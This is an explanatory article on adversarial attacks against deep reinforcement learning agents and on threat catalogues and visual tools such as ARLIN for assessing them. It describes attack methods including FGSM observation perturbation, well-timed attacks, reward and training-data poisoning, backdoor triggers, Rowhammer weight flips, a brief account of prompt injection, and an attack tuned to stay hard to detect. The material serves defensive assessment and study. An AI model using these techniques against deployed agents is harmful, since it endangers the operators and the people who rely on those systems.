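# Visual tools and risk assessment for finding threats to deep reinforcement learning agents

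## Deep reinforcement learning agents and how they are attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a deep neural network to choose the actions, so the agent can work from raw input such as camera images. Such agents have beaten human champions at Go and the video game Dota 2. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) also lists uses in driving, robotics, healthcare, financial trading and power grids.

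In several of those settings, somebody may have a reason to make the agent fail. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) distinguishes this problem from ordinary safety, which concerns whether an agent has learned to behave well when nobody interferes. A driving agent with a provably safe policy may still crash if an attacker alters its sensor readings. Attackers can also tamper with the rewards, plant a backdoor during training, or play against the agent, but changing its observations is the simplest attack and the one researchers have studied most.

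### The loop of observation, action and reward

The Atari 2600 version of the video game Pong is a convenient example. The agent moves a paddle up or down to meet a ball. At each time step t, the game is in a state sₜ, which consists of the positions and speeds of the ball and both paddles. The agent receives only an observation oₜ of this state, usually the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. One image alone would not show which way the ball is moving. The agent then chooses an action aₜ, the game moves to its next state, and the agent gets a reward rₜ of 1 for winning the point, −1 for losing it, and 0 the rest of the time. This loop repeats until the episode ends. We treat each point as an episode to keep the sums short.

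The policy, written π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return, which is the total reward from step t onwards with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point won fifty steps from now is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, of a point won now.

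Two averages of the return come up constantly in work on attacks. The value function V gives the expected return from a state when the agent follows its policy. The Q-value gives the expected return when the agent first takes a particular action and follows its policy after that:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Suppose the ball is about to drop from the top of the screen. If moving up meets the ball and wins the point fifty steps later, Q(s, up) is 0.605. If moving down loses the point ten steps later, Q(s, down) is −0.99¹⁰, about −0.904. If the policy moves up nine times in ten in this state, V(s) is 0.9 × 0.605 − 0.1 × 0.904, or about 0.454.

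A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every available action and takes the action with the highest value. Other algorithms, such as trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), train a network that outputs action probabilities directly.

### Why a small change can flip an action

A DQN agent takes the action with the highest score, however small the margin. If "up" scores only slightly higher than "down", an attacker only needs to shift the scores enough to put "down" ahead, and the agent will move down instead.

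Take a toy agent that receives two numbers, x and y, and whose score for up exceeds its score for down by

gap = 0.6x − 0.5y

At the observation (0.5, 0.5) the gap is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, and the agent moves up. An attacker who can shift each number by at most 0.05 can shrink the gap by lowering x and raising y. The observation becomes (0.45, 0.55), and the gap falls by 0.05 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.055 to 0.27 − 0.275 = −0.005, so the agent moves down. A random shift of the same size would probably have failed, because only one of the four ways to shift both numbers by 0.05 flips the choice.

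Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this reasoning into a recipe for whole networks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They designed it for image classifiers. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, a software library for testing agents, write it for a policy roughly like this:

õ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ L(π, o))

Here o is the true observation and õ is the altered one. The loss L rises as the network's output moves away from the action it would normally take. The gradient ∇ₒ L gives the rate at which the loss rises with each number in the observation. FGSM keeps only the sign of each rate and moves each number by ε in that direction, so no pixel or sensor reading changes by more than ε. For the toy agent, the signs are minus for x and plus for y, which gives the shift worked out above. FGSM needs only one gradient computation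 because it treats the network as linear near the current observation, although real networks are not linear. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each.

The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though the cap on the change to each input stays the same. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst shift changes a linear score by ε × m × n. In the toy case, that is 0.05 × 0.55 × 2, again 0.055. A Pong observation of four 84-by-84 images holds 28,224 numbers, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

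Random noise adds up far less, because its pushes up and down mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, its typical total grows only with the square root of n, which is 168 for 28,224 inputs. An aimed shift would move a linear score about 168 times as far as a random shift of the same size. (Networks with many inputs tend to give each one a smaller weight, so in practice the damage grows less steeply than the formula suggests.) Testing an agent with random noise is therefore a rather poor guide to how it will fare against an attacker.

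Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also trained a more complex network on randomly noisy digits, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. A similar network trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9%.

Researchers disagree about whether near-linearity is the root cause of adversarial examples. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) discusses it alongside competing explanations. One, that adversarial inputs sit in rare, isolated pockets of the input space, looked doubtful once researchers found that these inputs form dense regions. Another is that models rely on features that predict the right answer but break under small changes. An assessor can use the linear arithmetic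 without knowing which explanation is right.

### The first attacks on Atari agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied FGSM to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). FGSM needs a correct answer to push the model away from, but video games don't come with labeled correct moves. They used the agent's top-ranked action instead, assuming that a trained agent plays well. For DQN, they first converted the Q-values into probabilities, because simply choosing the action with the highest Q-value gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

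The researchers trained agents on Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command with DQN, TRPO and A3C, starting five agents from different random weights for each pairing of game and algorithm. They kept up to three of the best agents from each pairing and averaged the return over ten episodes. In many cases, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ε = 0.001) cut the return by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents, and those trained with DQN were the easiest to mislead. The damage was usually greatest when the attacker could concentrate the same total change in a few pixels. In one Pong frame, the best perturbation in effect drew a fake ball below the real one.

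A change of 0.001 is too small to register in ordinary image files, which store brightness in 256 levels about 0.004 apart. Huang and colleagues rightly present this as a sign of how invisible the attack is. But it also means that someone who tampers with a camera or a saved frame could hardly deliver the perturbation, because rounding would remove most of it. The attacker has to alter the input values just before they enter the network.

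All of this assumed white-box access, meaning the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, so Huang and colleagues had theirs train a substitute agent on the same game, compute the perturbation on the substitute, and apply it to the target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer between networks that have learned the same task. The attack weakened as the attacker knew less, and a substitute trained with a different algorithm did less damage than one trained with the same algorithm. In most games the black-box attack still lowered the return significantly, especially at larger ε.

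"Black-box" covers a wide range of assumptions about the attacker. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker starts with only recordings of the task done safely, possibly by another controller, and never queries the target outside its normal operation. This attacker has far less to work with than one who owns the simulator, so a result against one may not hold against the other.

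Writers usually, and reasonably, credit Huang and colleagues with the first demonstration of such attacks, though the group claims priority only for attacks on already trained agents and cites a slightly earlier report by Behzadan and Munir on disrupting an agent during training. The experiment was also small, with at most three agents per pairing, and covered only video games. Its central finding has held up, however. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes 2023 work in which even agents trained specifically for robustness were vulnerable to some perturbations.

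### What a sequence of steps adds

When an attack makes a deep reinforcement learning agent choose the wrong action, the mistake can compound because the action affects everything that follows. For example, an attacker might change only the picture a Pong agent sees, while the real ball still moves under the rules of the game. If the agent wrongly moves down, its paddle is in the wrong place on the next step, even if the attacker does nothing further. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this compounding as a basic difference from attacks on image classifiers, where misreading one picture does not affect the next.

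Errors can also persist inside agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change. These agents maintain a running estimate of the situation. Each estimate feeds into the next, so one bad image can corrupt later estimates too. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked four such agents on 20 simulated robot and control tasks and found early or frequent perturbations especially harmful.

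An attacker can also choose when to attack. An episode of L steps has 2^L possible combinations of steps to attack, and most of them waste effort. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) proposes a rule for choosing among them that takes little compute. At each step, the attacker subtracts the probability of the agent's least preferred action from that of its most preferred one, and attacks only if the difference exceeds a threshold. The idea is that a strong preference marks a moment when the choice matters. In the paper's Pong example, a perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, did the agent no harm. Another at step 84, when the ball was about to drop from the top of the screen, changed the agent's action from up to down, and it missed the ball.

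Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them. The attack used a slower, stronger search than FGSM to find perturbations, and aimed to make the agent choose its least preferred action. Driving seems similar. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) describes the useful moments to attack a driving agent as sparse and often occurring while the car crosses an intersection.

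Lin and colleagues also steered agents towards a state the attacker had chosen in advance. They predicted future screens, planned a sequence of actions leading to that state, and perturbed each observation so that the agent took the next action in the sequence. Over fewer than 40 steps, this worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were poorer.

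All this makes an attack harder to find. The harm may become visible many steps after the attacker intervened, and most steps of an attacked episode may be clean.

### The claim that tools are missing

In the explainability section of their October 2025 survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues write that the field lacks intuitive visualization tools and systematic frameworks for assessing risk. They say this "makes it difficult for agents to detect potential threats" or to respond to adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

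The claim is a single sentence with no citation or test. It deserves some weight because the people who made it had just reviewed the field, but they set out to cover work from 2021 to 2025 and may have missed older tools. Mohan and colleagues lent some support to the part about frameworks in June 2026, when they complained that most robustness studies still rely on their own custom code, with attack settings and measures that differ between studies. Their complaint is about benchmarks, however, and a benchmark does not by itself rank the risks of a particular system.

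The wording is also odd, because an agent has no use for a heat map. Most visual tools serve people, and a few lines earlier Wu and colleagues mention the operators of power grids and medical systems, who must understand a decision before they can assess its risk. The sentence groups together several users whose needs differ so much that an excellent tool for one could be worthless to another.

A developer who examines an agent before deployment has time and, normally, white-box access, so they can replay thousands of episodes, look inside the network and attack the agent on purpose. Zhang and colleagues designed their test procedure for this stage. The developer chooses the tasks, configures the attack, runs the agent while recording its internal quantities, and summarizes where it failed. A visualization that takes an hour to read is acceptable at this stage if it reveals a weakness.

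An operator supervises the agent while it runs and may have only seconds to decide whether to take over. The operator probably did not build the network and cannot be expected to interpret its activations. A useful display would quickly show an operator with little training that something is wrong and what the agent is reacting to.

The third user is an automatic monitor, a program that reads the agent's inputs and outputs at every step and raises an alarm. It needs numbers and a threshold, not a picture. This user best fits the survey's phrase about agents detecting threats, and here the survey itself describes existing work. One detector compares the agent's pattern of actions with a previously recorded pattern. According to the survey, it is less sensitive to intermittent attacks, which is how a well-timed attack on a Pong agent works.

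## Listing the threats an agent faces

Before choosing a tool for a developer, an operator or an automatic monitor, a team needs to know which attacks to look for. The usual starting point is a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For a learning agent, it has five parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, timing and budget.

### Building a threat model

Behzadan and Munir describe an experiment by Han and colleagues that supplies all five. The agent defends a computer network against spreading malware. At each step it can isolate and patch a machine, reconnect one, move the critical server, or do nothing. Its reward depends on whether the critical servers are safe, how many machines are infected, and the penalties for its moves.

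Han's attacker aims to compromise a critical server. Behzadan and Munir sort attackers' goals by which of three properties they violate, and security engineers use the same properties for any computer system. Confidentiality means that the policy, reward function and training method stay secret. Integrity, which Han's attacker violates, means that the agent learns and acts as its designer intended. Availability means that the agent can train or act when needed.

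A threat model should also specify what the attack does to the agent's behaviour. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on systems with one or several learning agents, distinguishes four aims: causing any change in behaviour, forcing a particular action, steering the agent to a chosen state, and changing the rewards it collects. Han and colleagues tried two versions of an attack, one that only kept the agent from taking its best action and one that forced a specific action.

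For knowledge, the split between white-box and black-box attackers is too coarse, because it covers only the agent. Behzadan and Munir ask separately what the attacker knows about the environment. Someone who knows the rules of Pong and sees every move can predict the game and plan several perturbations ahead. With only occasional glimpses of the agent's moves, the same person may have to give up on planning. Han and colleagues gave one attacker the agent's network and made another train substitutes. Both compromised the critical servers in most cases, with no significant difference between them, so secrecy about the weights would have bought this defender very little. (It bought more in the Atari experiments of Huang and colleagues, where black-box attacks were weaker.)

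The attacker could change only what the agent observes, by making the malware detector miss an infected machine or flag a healthy one. Han and colleagues attacked the agent after training and, separately, during it. The training attack flipped the signs of the rewards that mattered most to the agent's learning, in at most 5% of the experiences at each training step. This only delayed learning, and the agent eventually found the best actions. However, a developer who stopped training on a fixed date could deploy the agent before it had found them.

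The budget limits how much the attacker can change. Han's attacker could cause only a set number of false detections per step. Standen and colleagues break a budget for altered observations into magnitude, scope and tempo. For a single agent, and in the notation of the previous section, their definition is roughly:

õ = v(o, Δ, Σ(s)) if Θ(s) ≤ α

õ = o otherwise

The attacker uses the function v, such as FGSM, to compute a perturbation. The magnitude Δ is the cap written earlier as ε, and the scope Σ(s) is the set of numbers the attacker may change in state s. The attacker decides whether to attack by comparing the tempo Θ with a threshold α. The timing rule of Lin and colleagues fits this form if Θ is the negative of the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions, and α is the negative of the gap at which the attack starts.

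A Pong attacker who may alter only the newest of the four images, on a quarter of the steps, can change at most 250 × 7,056 = 1,764,000 numbers in a 1,000-step episode. An attacker without those two limits could change 28,224,000, sixteen times as many. A report that gave only the magnitude of the changes, say 0.001, would not distinguish the two attackers.

### Where an attacker can interfere

The published catalogues describe how attacks work but rarely what a person would notice, so most of the symptoms below are inferred from how the attacks work. Behzadan and Munir give two reasons to be cautious about any symptom. Agents explore while they learn, so their training data shifts even when nobody interferes. Many trained agents also keep some randomness in their actions, so one odd move is weak evidence of an attack.

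An attacker can alter an agent's observations without using any software. Clark and colleagues, whose work Behzadan and Munir review, changed a robot's path by sending artificial ultrasonic pings to its collision sensors. A robot under this attack swerves around an object that isn't there, and a reading that no other sensor confirms is a warning sign. Some attacks require no knowledge of the agent. Standen and colleagues found three papers in which changes that people cope with easily, such as rotated images or different colours, degraded agents' performance.

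An attacker may instead change the action after the network has chosen it. The recorded observations and the agent's choices then look normal, but the motor does something else. This mismatch between the commanded and executed actions is visible only if the system logs both. Standen and colleagues suggest measuring such attacks by regret, the gap between the action taken and the best one available in hindsight. In the earlier Pong example, swapping up for down gives a regret of 0.605 + 0.904 = 1.509. Regret at the attacked step indicates how much harm one wrong action can do. If regret stays high on later steps, the agent is coping badly with the unfamiliar state that followed.

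An attacker can manipulate an agent through its environment while leaving every sensor reading accurate. Behzadan and Munir trained a second driving agent whose manoeuvres led the target car into collisions. An assessor might see repeated near-misses in similar situations that ordinary traffic seldom produces. During training, an attacker can also alter the environment's dynamics, the rules by which actions lead to new states. Wu and colleagues describe one such attack that includes a penalty for large changes, to keep it inconspicuous. The developer would notice it, if at all, by testing the trained agent in a clean copy of the environment and finding that it did worse.

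When several agents share an environment, an opponent can beat the target agent with moves the target never learned to handle (a later section covers these adversarial policies). Teammates may also exchange messages, which an attacker on the network can intercept and alter. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) uses gradients to identify the most susceptible messages, agents and time steps. The likely symptom is that the team stops coordinating even though each member's sensors work. Comparing sent and received messages would reveal the alteration, but would not catch false messages sent by a compromised teammate. Standen and colleagues also point out that people often can't read the messages agents learn to send, so the attacker has little reason to keep the change small.

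Tampering with rewards can teach an agent the wrong behavior. If a driving agent earns reward for approaching a destination and the distance is calculated from GPS, false GPS signals can teach it wrong routes. Wu and colleagues report that Sarkar and colleagues changed only when rewards arrived. Random delays and omissions reduced Atari agents to nearly random play, and a targeted version induced the attacker's chosen action in 75% of the targeted states. A developer can check for tampering by recomputing the rewards from the recorded states and comparing them with the logged rewards. In the GPS case, this check needs an independent record of the car's position because the recorded position is also false.

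Attackers can also target the training data. A DQN agent stores its experiences in a memory and learns from random samples of them. Behzadan and Munir perturbed a Pong agent's observations during training, and the agent took about as many steps to learn a policy that always lost as it would normally need to learn to play well. Such a failure is obvious. In a later experiment, they began the attack when agents were already playing at or near their best. Agents that received perturbed observations 20% or 40% of the time got worse and then recovered, while those attacked 80% or 100% of the time did not recover. A dip in the learning curve is therefore a plausible warning sign, although ordinary exploration also causes dips. A backdoor may not cause a dip. MARNet, an attack covered by Wu and colleagues, combines a trigger with altered actions and rewards, and the poisoned team plays normally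 until the trigger appears.

Anyone who can write to the file of model weights can change the policy directly. Doing so changes the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, so it no longer matches the released version's. Stealing the policy changes neither the file nor the agent's behaviour. Chen and colleagues, whose work is also in Wu's survey, identified an agent's training algorithm from its sequences of actions and then trained an imitator on its recorded behaviour. A defender might at most notice an unusual number of queries, and an attacker who only watches the agent makes none.

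Hardware attacks can get around the hash check by changing only the copy of the network's weights in memory, which leaves the hash of the file on disk unchanged. In some memory chips, repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows can flip stored bits, an effect called Rowhammer. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A weight that large can outweigh everything else in the network, and the agent may then repeat one action regardless of what it observes.

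### Three catalogues compared

Three surveys organize these threats for reinforcement learning in particular. The table shows where each puts the eight points of attack.

| Point of attack | Behzadan and Munir | Standen and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Sensors | Observation perturbation | State space |
| Actions | Actuator | Action perturbation | Action space |
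| Rewards | Reward signal | Outside its scope | Reward function |
| Environment dynamics | Environment | Only through another agent's moves | State space |
| Other agents | No heading | Three of its five categories | No heading |
| Training data | Experience memory | Outside its scope | Spread over state and reward |
| Model weights | Theft only | Outside its scope | Model space |
| Computing hardware | No heading | No heading | No heading |

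Behzadan and Munir wrote their list in 2018, when there was little research to catalogue, and it is strongest as a checklist. They went through the components of an agent and asked how an attacker could reach each one, whether or not anyone had tried. They knew of no studies of attacks on actuators or on confidentiality but included both, and researchers have since studied them.

Standen and colleagues instead started from 57 papers with experiments. *ACM Computing Surveys* published a version of their survey in 2025. They cover only attacks on agents that have finished training, so an assessor who relied on them alone would miss poisoned rewards and backdoors. Their contribution is the detail on threats involving other agents. They distinguish between altering a teammate's message, sending a false message, and making legal moves that confuse the target. They also noticed that the most common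 mathematical model in this literature, the Markov decision process, does not include an attacker. It contains states, actions, transitions and rewards for one agent, so a researcher who uses it has to describe the attack separately.

They call attacks through legal moves the most feasible but least effective kind, yet they report that one such attack was highly effective in the video game StarCraft II. They don't compare the kinds of attack by measurement, and elsewhere they say only that they believe direct attacks are more powerful, so an assessor shouldn't rank threats by their judgements of severity.

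The survey by Wu and colleagues is the most recent and broadest of the three on training. For example, it includes an attack on federated learning, in which several agents train a shared model without pooling their data. A few malicious participants could poison the model for everyone. But the survey's sorting of attacks is unreliable. Wu and colleagues define attacks on the model space as changes to a model's structure or weights, but the attacks they discuss under that heading copy a policy without altering it. They also list ReLara as a reward attack, though it is a method for helping agents learn when rewards are rare.

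They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had comprehensively reviewed attacks and adversarial training for deep reinforcement learning, but Behzadan and Munir, and later Ilahi and colleagues, had reviewed both attacks and defences years earlier. Because the team missed these reviews, it is more likely that they missed older tools too. None of the three catalogues systematically records symptoms or likelihoods, so they help an assessor list threats much more than detect or rank them.

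The look-ahead action space attack by Lee and colleagues shows how much the choice of catalogue can matter. It alters the actions of agents in simulated control tasks such as landing a spacecraft. The attacker can change the actions only by a fixed total amount over several steps. It simulates what will happen and concentrates the changes on the steps and parts of the action where they will do the most harm. A simpler version just minimizes the reward at each step.

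In Behzadan and Munir's scheme, this is an integrity attack on the actuator. Standen and colleagues list it as a white-box action perturbation against a trained agent, aimed at the agent's reward. Wu and colleagues also put it under the action space, but their table marks it as a black-box attack during training. The two entries therefore contradict each other on what the attacker knows and when the attack happens. Standen and colleagues are probably right about the attacker's knowledge, since Wu and colleagues write that the simpler version uses projected gradient descent, which normally requires the network's gradients. Because Wu's table lists the attack under training, someone searching it for threats to a deployed agent would not find this one.

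### General catalogues and language-model agents

Security teams are more likely to know two catalogues that cover machine learning as a whole. MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), whose 2025 edition divides attacks first by whether they target a predictive or a generative system.

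Neither is organized around the loop of observation, action and reward. An assessor can reuse their general entries on altered inputs and poisoned training data, but the specialist surveys cover altered actions and hostile teammates more fully. ATLAS also covers the steps before the attack, such as reconnaissance and gaining initial access to the system, which those surveys mostly omit. A threat model that assumes the attacker has access to the camera feed should include how the attacker got it.

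Newer threat lists concentrate on agents built on language models. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A controller that turns sensor readings into motor commands takes no written instructions, so prompt injection doesn't apply to it unless the designer adds a language model, for example to read road signs. The list's entries on poisoned training data, compromised third-party components and excessive permissions apply to both kinds of agent. A developer can easily limit a robot arm's permissions by capping its speed or force outside the neural network, where a perturbed observation can't change the limit.

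## Visual maps of an agent's states and episodes

To find where a particular agent is weak, which a list of threats doesn't show, a developer has to study what the agent does over thousands of steps, far too many to watch one at a time. Some tools condense the recorded steps into a map or graph that groups similar situations, so the developer can see where the agent fails and how it got there.

ARLIN is a good tool to start with because its developers designed it to find weak points in a trained agent before deployment (Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues, 2023, *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance*). MITRE, which also maintains the ATLAS catalogue, released it as a free Python library in 2023. Its main ideas are older. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) mapped the internal activity of DQN agents on three Atari games and proposed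 the semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP), the graph that ARLIN builds in its last step.

### From recorded steps to a map

ARLIN first runs the agent and records the observation, action, reward and step number at every step, and whether the episode ended. Each record also includes values from inside the agent's network, such as hidden-layer activations. In MITRE's *Explainability Tutorial*, the developer collects 50,000 records from a publicly available agent that lands a spacecraft in LunarLander, a simple simulated game. The agent's training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), produces a policy and a critic, which estimates the value function V.

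The map in the tutorial compares steps by their activations instead of their raw observations. An example from Zahavy and colleagues, based on the game Seaquest, shows why this helps. The player's submarine refills its air supply by surfacing, but the player loses a life if it surfaces without having picked up a diver. Only a few pixels show whether a diver is aboard, so a comparison based on pixels would place the two situations close together. A network that has learned the game has to respond to them differently, so its activations are more likely to separate them.

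A layer's activations contain too many numbers to plot. Zahavy and colleagues had 512 for each of 120,000 game states. They cut these to 50 with principal component analysis, a standard linear method, and then made the map with t-SNE, which ARLIN also uses. t-SNE works with similarities between pairs of records. If records i and j have activations xᵢ and xⱼ and positions yᵢ and yⱼ on the map, their similarities are proportional to

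in the network: exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

on the map: 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

The algorithm moves the points around until the similarities on the map match those in the network as closely as it can get them.

The map formula falls off more slowly with distance. This keeps the points from crowding together in the middle, but it also distorts distances. With σᵢ set to 1 and the constants of proportionality left out, two records at distance 1 in the network have a similarity of 0.607, which corresponds to a distance of 0.81 on the map. At distance 3 the similarity is 0.011, which corresponds to 9.4 on the map. Tripling the distance in the network therefore makes it nearly twelve times as large on the map. The algorithm also picks a separate σᵢ for each record, larger where records are sparse, so a tight group and a loose one can look equally compact. The distance between two groups on the map is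 therefore poor evidence of how differently the network represents them.

Closeness is more reliable, in that records close together in the network usually stay close on the map. But records close together on the map may still have little in common, because the matching rule penalizes a layout heavily for separating similar records and only lightly for putting dissimilar ones together.

The developer must also choose the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours t-SNE uses for each record. MITRE's tutorial sets it to 500 without explanation, although many t-SNE programs default to 30. A high value tends to bring out the broad layout at the expense of small groups. If an unusual failure left only 40 records, most of their neighbours would have to come from other situations, and the failure might not stand out. The tutorial also fixes the random seed, so everyone who runs it should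 get the same picture, but another seed could produce a different layout from the same data.

ARLIN then colours the map by how far the episode had progressed, by the action the agent took, and by the agent's confidence, meaning the probability of its most likely action. Distance on the map doesn't measure how much an attacker would have to change the observation to flip the agent's action, so a developer can't conclude from the map that points near the border between two actions are vulnerable to small perturbations.

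### Clusters and the routes between them

ARLIN next divides the records into clusters. One available method is k-means, which starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats the last two steps. The tutorial sets the number of clusters for ordinary steps to 20, and ARLIN produces six more for the first and last steps of episodes. ARLIN clusters the recorded data, not the t-SNE map, so the map's distortions don't affect the clusters.

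For a cluster C with n records, ARLIN computes three averages:

confidence(C) = (1/n) Σ maxₐ π(a | oₜ)

expected return(C) = (1/n) Σ V(sₜ)

reward(C) = (1/n) Σ rₜ

Low confidence is hard to interpret. Tapley and colleagues list three possible causes: the agent had too little training in that situation, the situation is difficult, or the choice of action makes no difference. High confidence can mean that the situation is easy or that it is very important. For security, high-confidence clusters deserve at least as much attention as low-confidence ones, because the timing rule of Lin and colleagues selects moments of high confidence for an attack.

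The last step turns the clusters into a SAMDP. Each cluster becomes a node, and an arrow joins two nodes if the agent ever moved from one to the other. With N(i → j) for the number of recorded moves from cluster i to cluster j, the probability on the arrow is

P(i → j) = N(i → j) / Σₖ N(i → k)

where the sum covers every cluster k that the agent moved to from i. Zahavy and colleagues call everything the agent does between entering one cluster and entering the next a skill, and they estimate its length from the recorded steps. An episode of several hundred steps then becomes a short route through a few nodes. ARLIN can display the whole graph, only the likeliest moves, the routes between two chosen clusters, or every route into a final cluster, with or without the actions that cause each move.

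A developer can use the routes to find the last cluster from which the agent may still either succeed or fail. But the probabilities on a route can mislead, because a SAMDP does not record how the agent reached a cluster. Suppose 50 episodes enter cluster B from cluster A and all crash, while another 50 enter B from cluster C and all land safely. The graph gives B a 50% chance of leading to a crash, so a developer who traces the route from A through B would estimate the risk at 50%, although every episode on that route crashed. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that their model can lack the property that makes it valid to multiply the probabilities along a route.

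Zahavy and colleagues also took more care over the clustering than ARLIN appears to. Ordinary k-means ignores the order of the records, so a single episode can switch back and forth between two clusters. They changed the method to compare a window of consecutive steps with each cluster centre. They also built several candidate graphs and chose among them. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) describes choosing a graph by how well it predicts the recorded moves and how simple it is, but the paper is labelled work in progress and gives no numerical results for these criteria. ARLIN's user picks the number of clusters by hand. A sensible precaution is to repeat the analysis with, say, 15 and 30 clusters and with other random seeds, and to trust only the weak points that keep appearing.

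### ARLIN's LunarLander example

In LunarLander, the agent fires a main engine and two side engines to land a craft between two flags. Tapley and colleagues interpret four of the clusters.

Clusters 20 and 21 contain the two kinds of starting position. The agent's confidence and expected return are both lower in cluster 21, so Tapley and colleagues call it a poor place to start. They don't report how many episodes from each start ended in failure, which the recorded data would show directly, without relying on the critic.

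In cluster 9, the agent is confident even though it receives little reward (the tutorial describes the reward as negative) and its expected return is near zero. Tapley and colleagues conclude that the agent is making a late correction and accepts a small loss of reward to land properly. Screenshots from the cluster show the craft moving left to get between the flags. An early step with bad prospects could also have a low expected return, so a developer should use the step numbers stored by ARLIN to check that these steps come late in the episode.

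Clusters 23 and 24 both contain failures. In cluster 23 the craft hits the ground too hard and crashes, and in cluster 24 it drifts off the side of the screen. LunarLander gives a reward of −100 for either, so the reward alone can't separate them. The expected return can. At the last step of an episode no further reward will follow, which means the return is simply the last reward, and the critic's error is

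gap = rₜ − V(sₜ)

Tapley and colleagues publish charts without the underlying numbers, so the numbers in this example are invented. If the critic's estimate is −60 just before the crash, the gap is −100 − (−60) = −40. If the estimate is 40 just before the craft leaves the screen, the gap is −100 − 40 = −140. The critic had largely predicted the crash, but its estimate was still favourable when the craft drifted off screen, so Tapley and colleagues call cluster 23 an expected failure and cluster 24 an unexpected one.

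The simple subtraction works only at the end of an episode. Halfway through a good flight, V might be 150 and the reward for the current step 1 without anything being wrong. For earlier steps, the comparison is rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which adds the discounted value of the next state.

An unexpected failure is a useful lead, because it may mark a situation that the agent seldom met in training. But the estimate comes from the critic, which doesn't choose the actions, so a large gap may come from a poor critic as easily as from a poor policy. An attack could also produce a large gap by ruining a landing that was going well. Tapley and colleagues recorded an unattacked agent, so their example doesn't show whether this would happen.

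Some of the interpretation is weaker. The tutorial infers that cluster 25 is the rarer of two clusters of successful landings because its values vary less, and low variance usually means a small cluster. But a thousand nearly identical landings would also vary little. Counting the records in each cluster would show which is rarer. The tutorial also treats a few screenshots as proof of its conclusions. They confirm how the episodes ended, but a developer could have found the same two failures by sorting the episodes by return and watching the worst ones. Beyond that, ARLIN groups similar failures and shows the routes that lead to them.

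A map can group only what the agent did during recording. If a LunarLander episode lasts about 300 steps, 50,000 records cover about 167 episodes. A failure that happens once in 200 episodes has a 0.995¹⁶⁷, or 43%, chance of never appearing in the data. An attacker makes this worse by steering the agent into situations it seldom reaches on its own. A backdoor trigger may never occur in clean episodes, leaving no cluster to inspect. A developer could also record attacked episodes and compare how often the agent visits each cluster with and without the attack. Attackers can study the same output. *Exploiting explainability for reinforcement learning model assurance* (Tapley and Weissman, 2024) used it to lower an agent's performance while limiting how detectable the attack was.

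MITRE seems to have stopped developing ARLIN. A catalogue entry for MITRE's *ARLIN* (2023), refreshed in April 2025, dates the last code change to 6 February 2024, three months after the repository was created. MITRE's *Welcome to ARLIN’s Documentation!* (2023) lists version 1.0 and a 2023 copyright. MITRE had tested the library only on Ubuntu 18.04, released in 2018, so a team that adopts ARLIN now should expect to maintain it.

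### Interactive systems

ARLIN produces fixed charts, so a developer who wants a different view has to write more code. Interactive systems let the user click on a point, a step or an episode to see more detail. Zahavy and colleagues already had such a system in 2016. Clicking a point on their map showed the game screen and a saliency map, which is a heat map of the pixels that most affected the network's output. The user could then step forwards or backwards through the episode.

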